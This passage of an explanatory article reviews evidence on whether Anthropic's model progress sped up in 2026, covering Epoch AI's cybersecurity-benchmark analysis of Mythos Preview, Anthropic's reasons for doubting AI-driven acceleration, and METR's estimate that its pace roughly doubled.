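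Outside researchers could not repeat the AECI analysis because most of the benchmarks are private, but they could check Anthropic's more specific claim of a leap in hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in the same way as the main index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

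Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview's lead came largely from four sets of tests, including one that Anthropic created. Epoch chose to study hacking after Anthropic had announced a leap there, so the result doesn't show how often a model jumps ahead in some field. It is still good evidence for the leap in hacking, because the interval excludes zero and most of the tests came from other organisations.

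GPT-5.5, from another company, also beat the trend that spring, so progress in hacking may have sped up across the industry, or a straight line may have been the wrong curve to fit. In either case, Mythos Preview would still stand out, but by less than seven months.

Some early comparisons found no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributed this partly to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Several testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Other benchmarks were nearly saturated and could not separate the models. A model's position on a chart may therefore depend on which version someone tested and when.

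Epoch also found that 21 organisations reported 142% more serious software flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The timing fits a jump in capability, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and more searching would find more flaws even with an older model. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain.

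### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

A faster pace would matter more if AI had caused it, since each new model could then speed up work on the next. Anthropic uses the AECI as a first check for this. If overall progress has not sped up, the company reasons, AI can't be speeding it up much. But AI might be speeding up progress that would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic wrote in September that its use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

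For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace.

- **Human research explained the gains.** Staff who had made the advances said that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it could say least about in public.
- **The slope looks backwards.** Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models. What Mythos Preview itself could contribute would appear only in later ones.
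- **Faster work is not equally faster progress.** Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two.
- **Reported breakthroughs shrank.** Employees had credited the model with several major contributions to research. On closer inspection, each was real but smaller than it had first seemed.

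The second reason is about which model to credit, so it doesn't count against an AI-driven speed-up before April. The first reason would count against one, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

The third is the easiest to examine. Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would take about a fortyfold gain in productivity, roughly ten times the reported fourfold gain. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies that a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, while Greenblatt's implies that a 5.6-fold gain would double it. They disagree mainly about the value of extra research labor when computing power is limited, which can't be determined from a trend line.

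The fourfold figure is itself doubtful. It came from an informal, voluntary poll of staff, and METR later suspected that respondents had overestimated the effect.

### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

In November 2026, the outside evaluator METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic's pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have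 been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR's figure is less fragile than Anthropic's from April because it covers a year instead of two months. But even over a year, a single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose Anthropic kept to its old pace of 13.6 points a year, apart from one jump of 5.8 points in April 2026. If its releases were spread evenly over the year from October 2025, a line fitted to them would rise 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the old one, depending on whether the two lines had to meet. The jump could therefore account for more than half of the acceleration METR measured, but not all of it, because METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the old pace.

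Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In April, the writer Ramez Naam had already used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and found a smaller jump. That conversion is shaky, because at least one converted score did not match Epoch's published figure.

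METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but thought that other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Whether that crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on how one reads the policy. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it does, because the policy now requires only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

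Anthropic's own estimates were already close to a twofold acceleration in August. In its public risk report, the company said that AI was accelerating progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

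Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several possible interpretations.

The AECI should eventually show whether April was a one-time jump or part of a lasting speed-up. The table gives the expected lead over the old trend line, in points, if the pace before October 2025 was 13.6 points a year.

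| Account | April 2026 | September 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in April 2026 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025 | 6 | 11 | 18 |

The two accounts fit Mythos Preview equally well. The published September scores fit the jump better, since Mythos 5.1's lead was similar to those of earlier Mythos models. But METR also saw results for unreleased models, and Fable 5.2 has since beaten the trend on Epoch's public index by about six points. By April 2027, the two accounts' predictions will differ by 12 points, twice Mythos Preview's original lead. Anthropic will be able to measure that difference if it has enough hard benchmarks by then.
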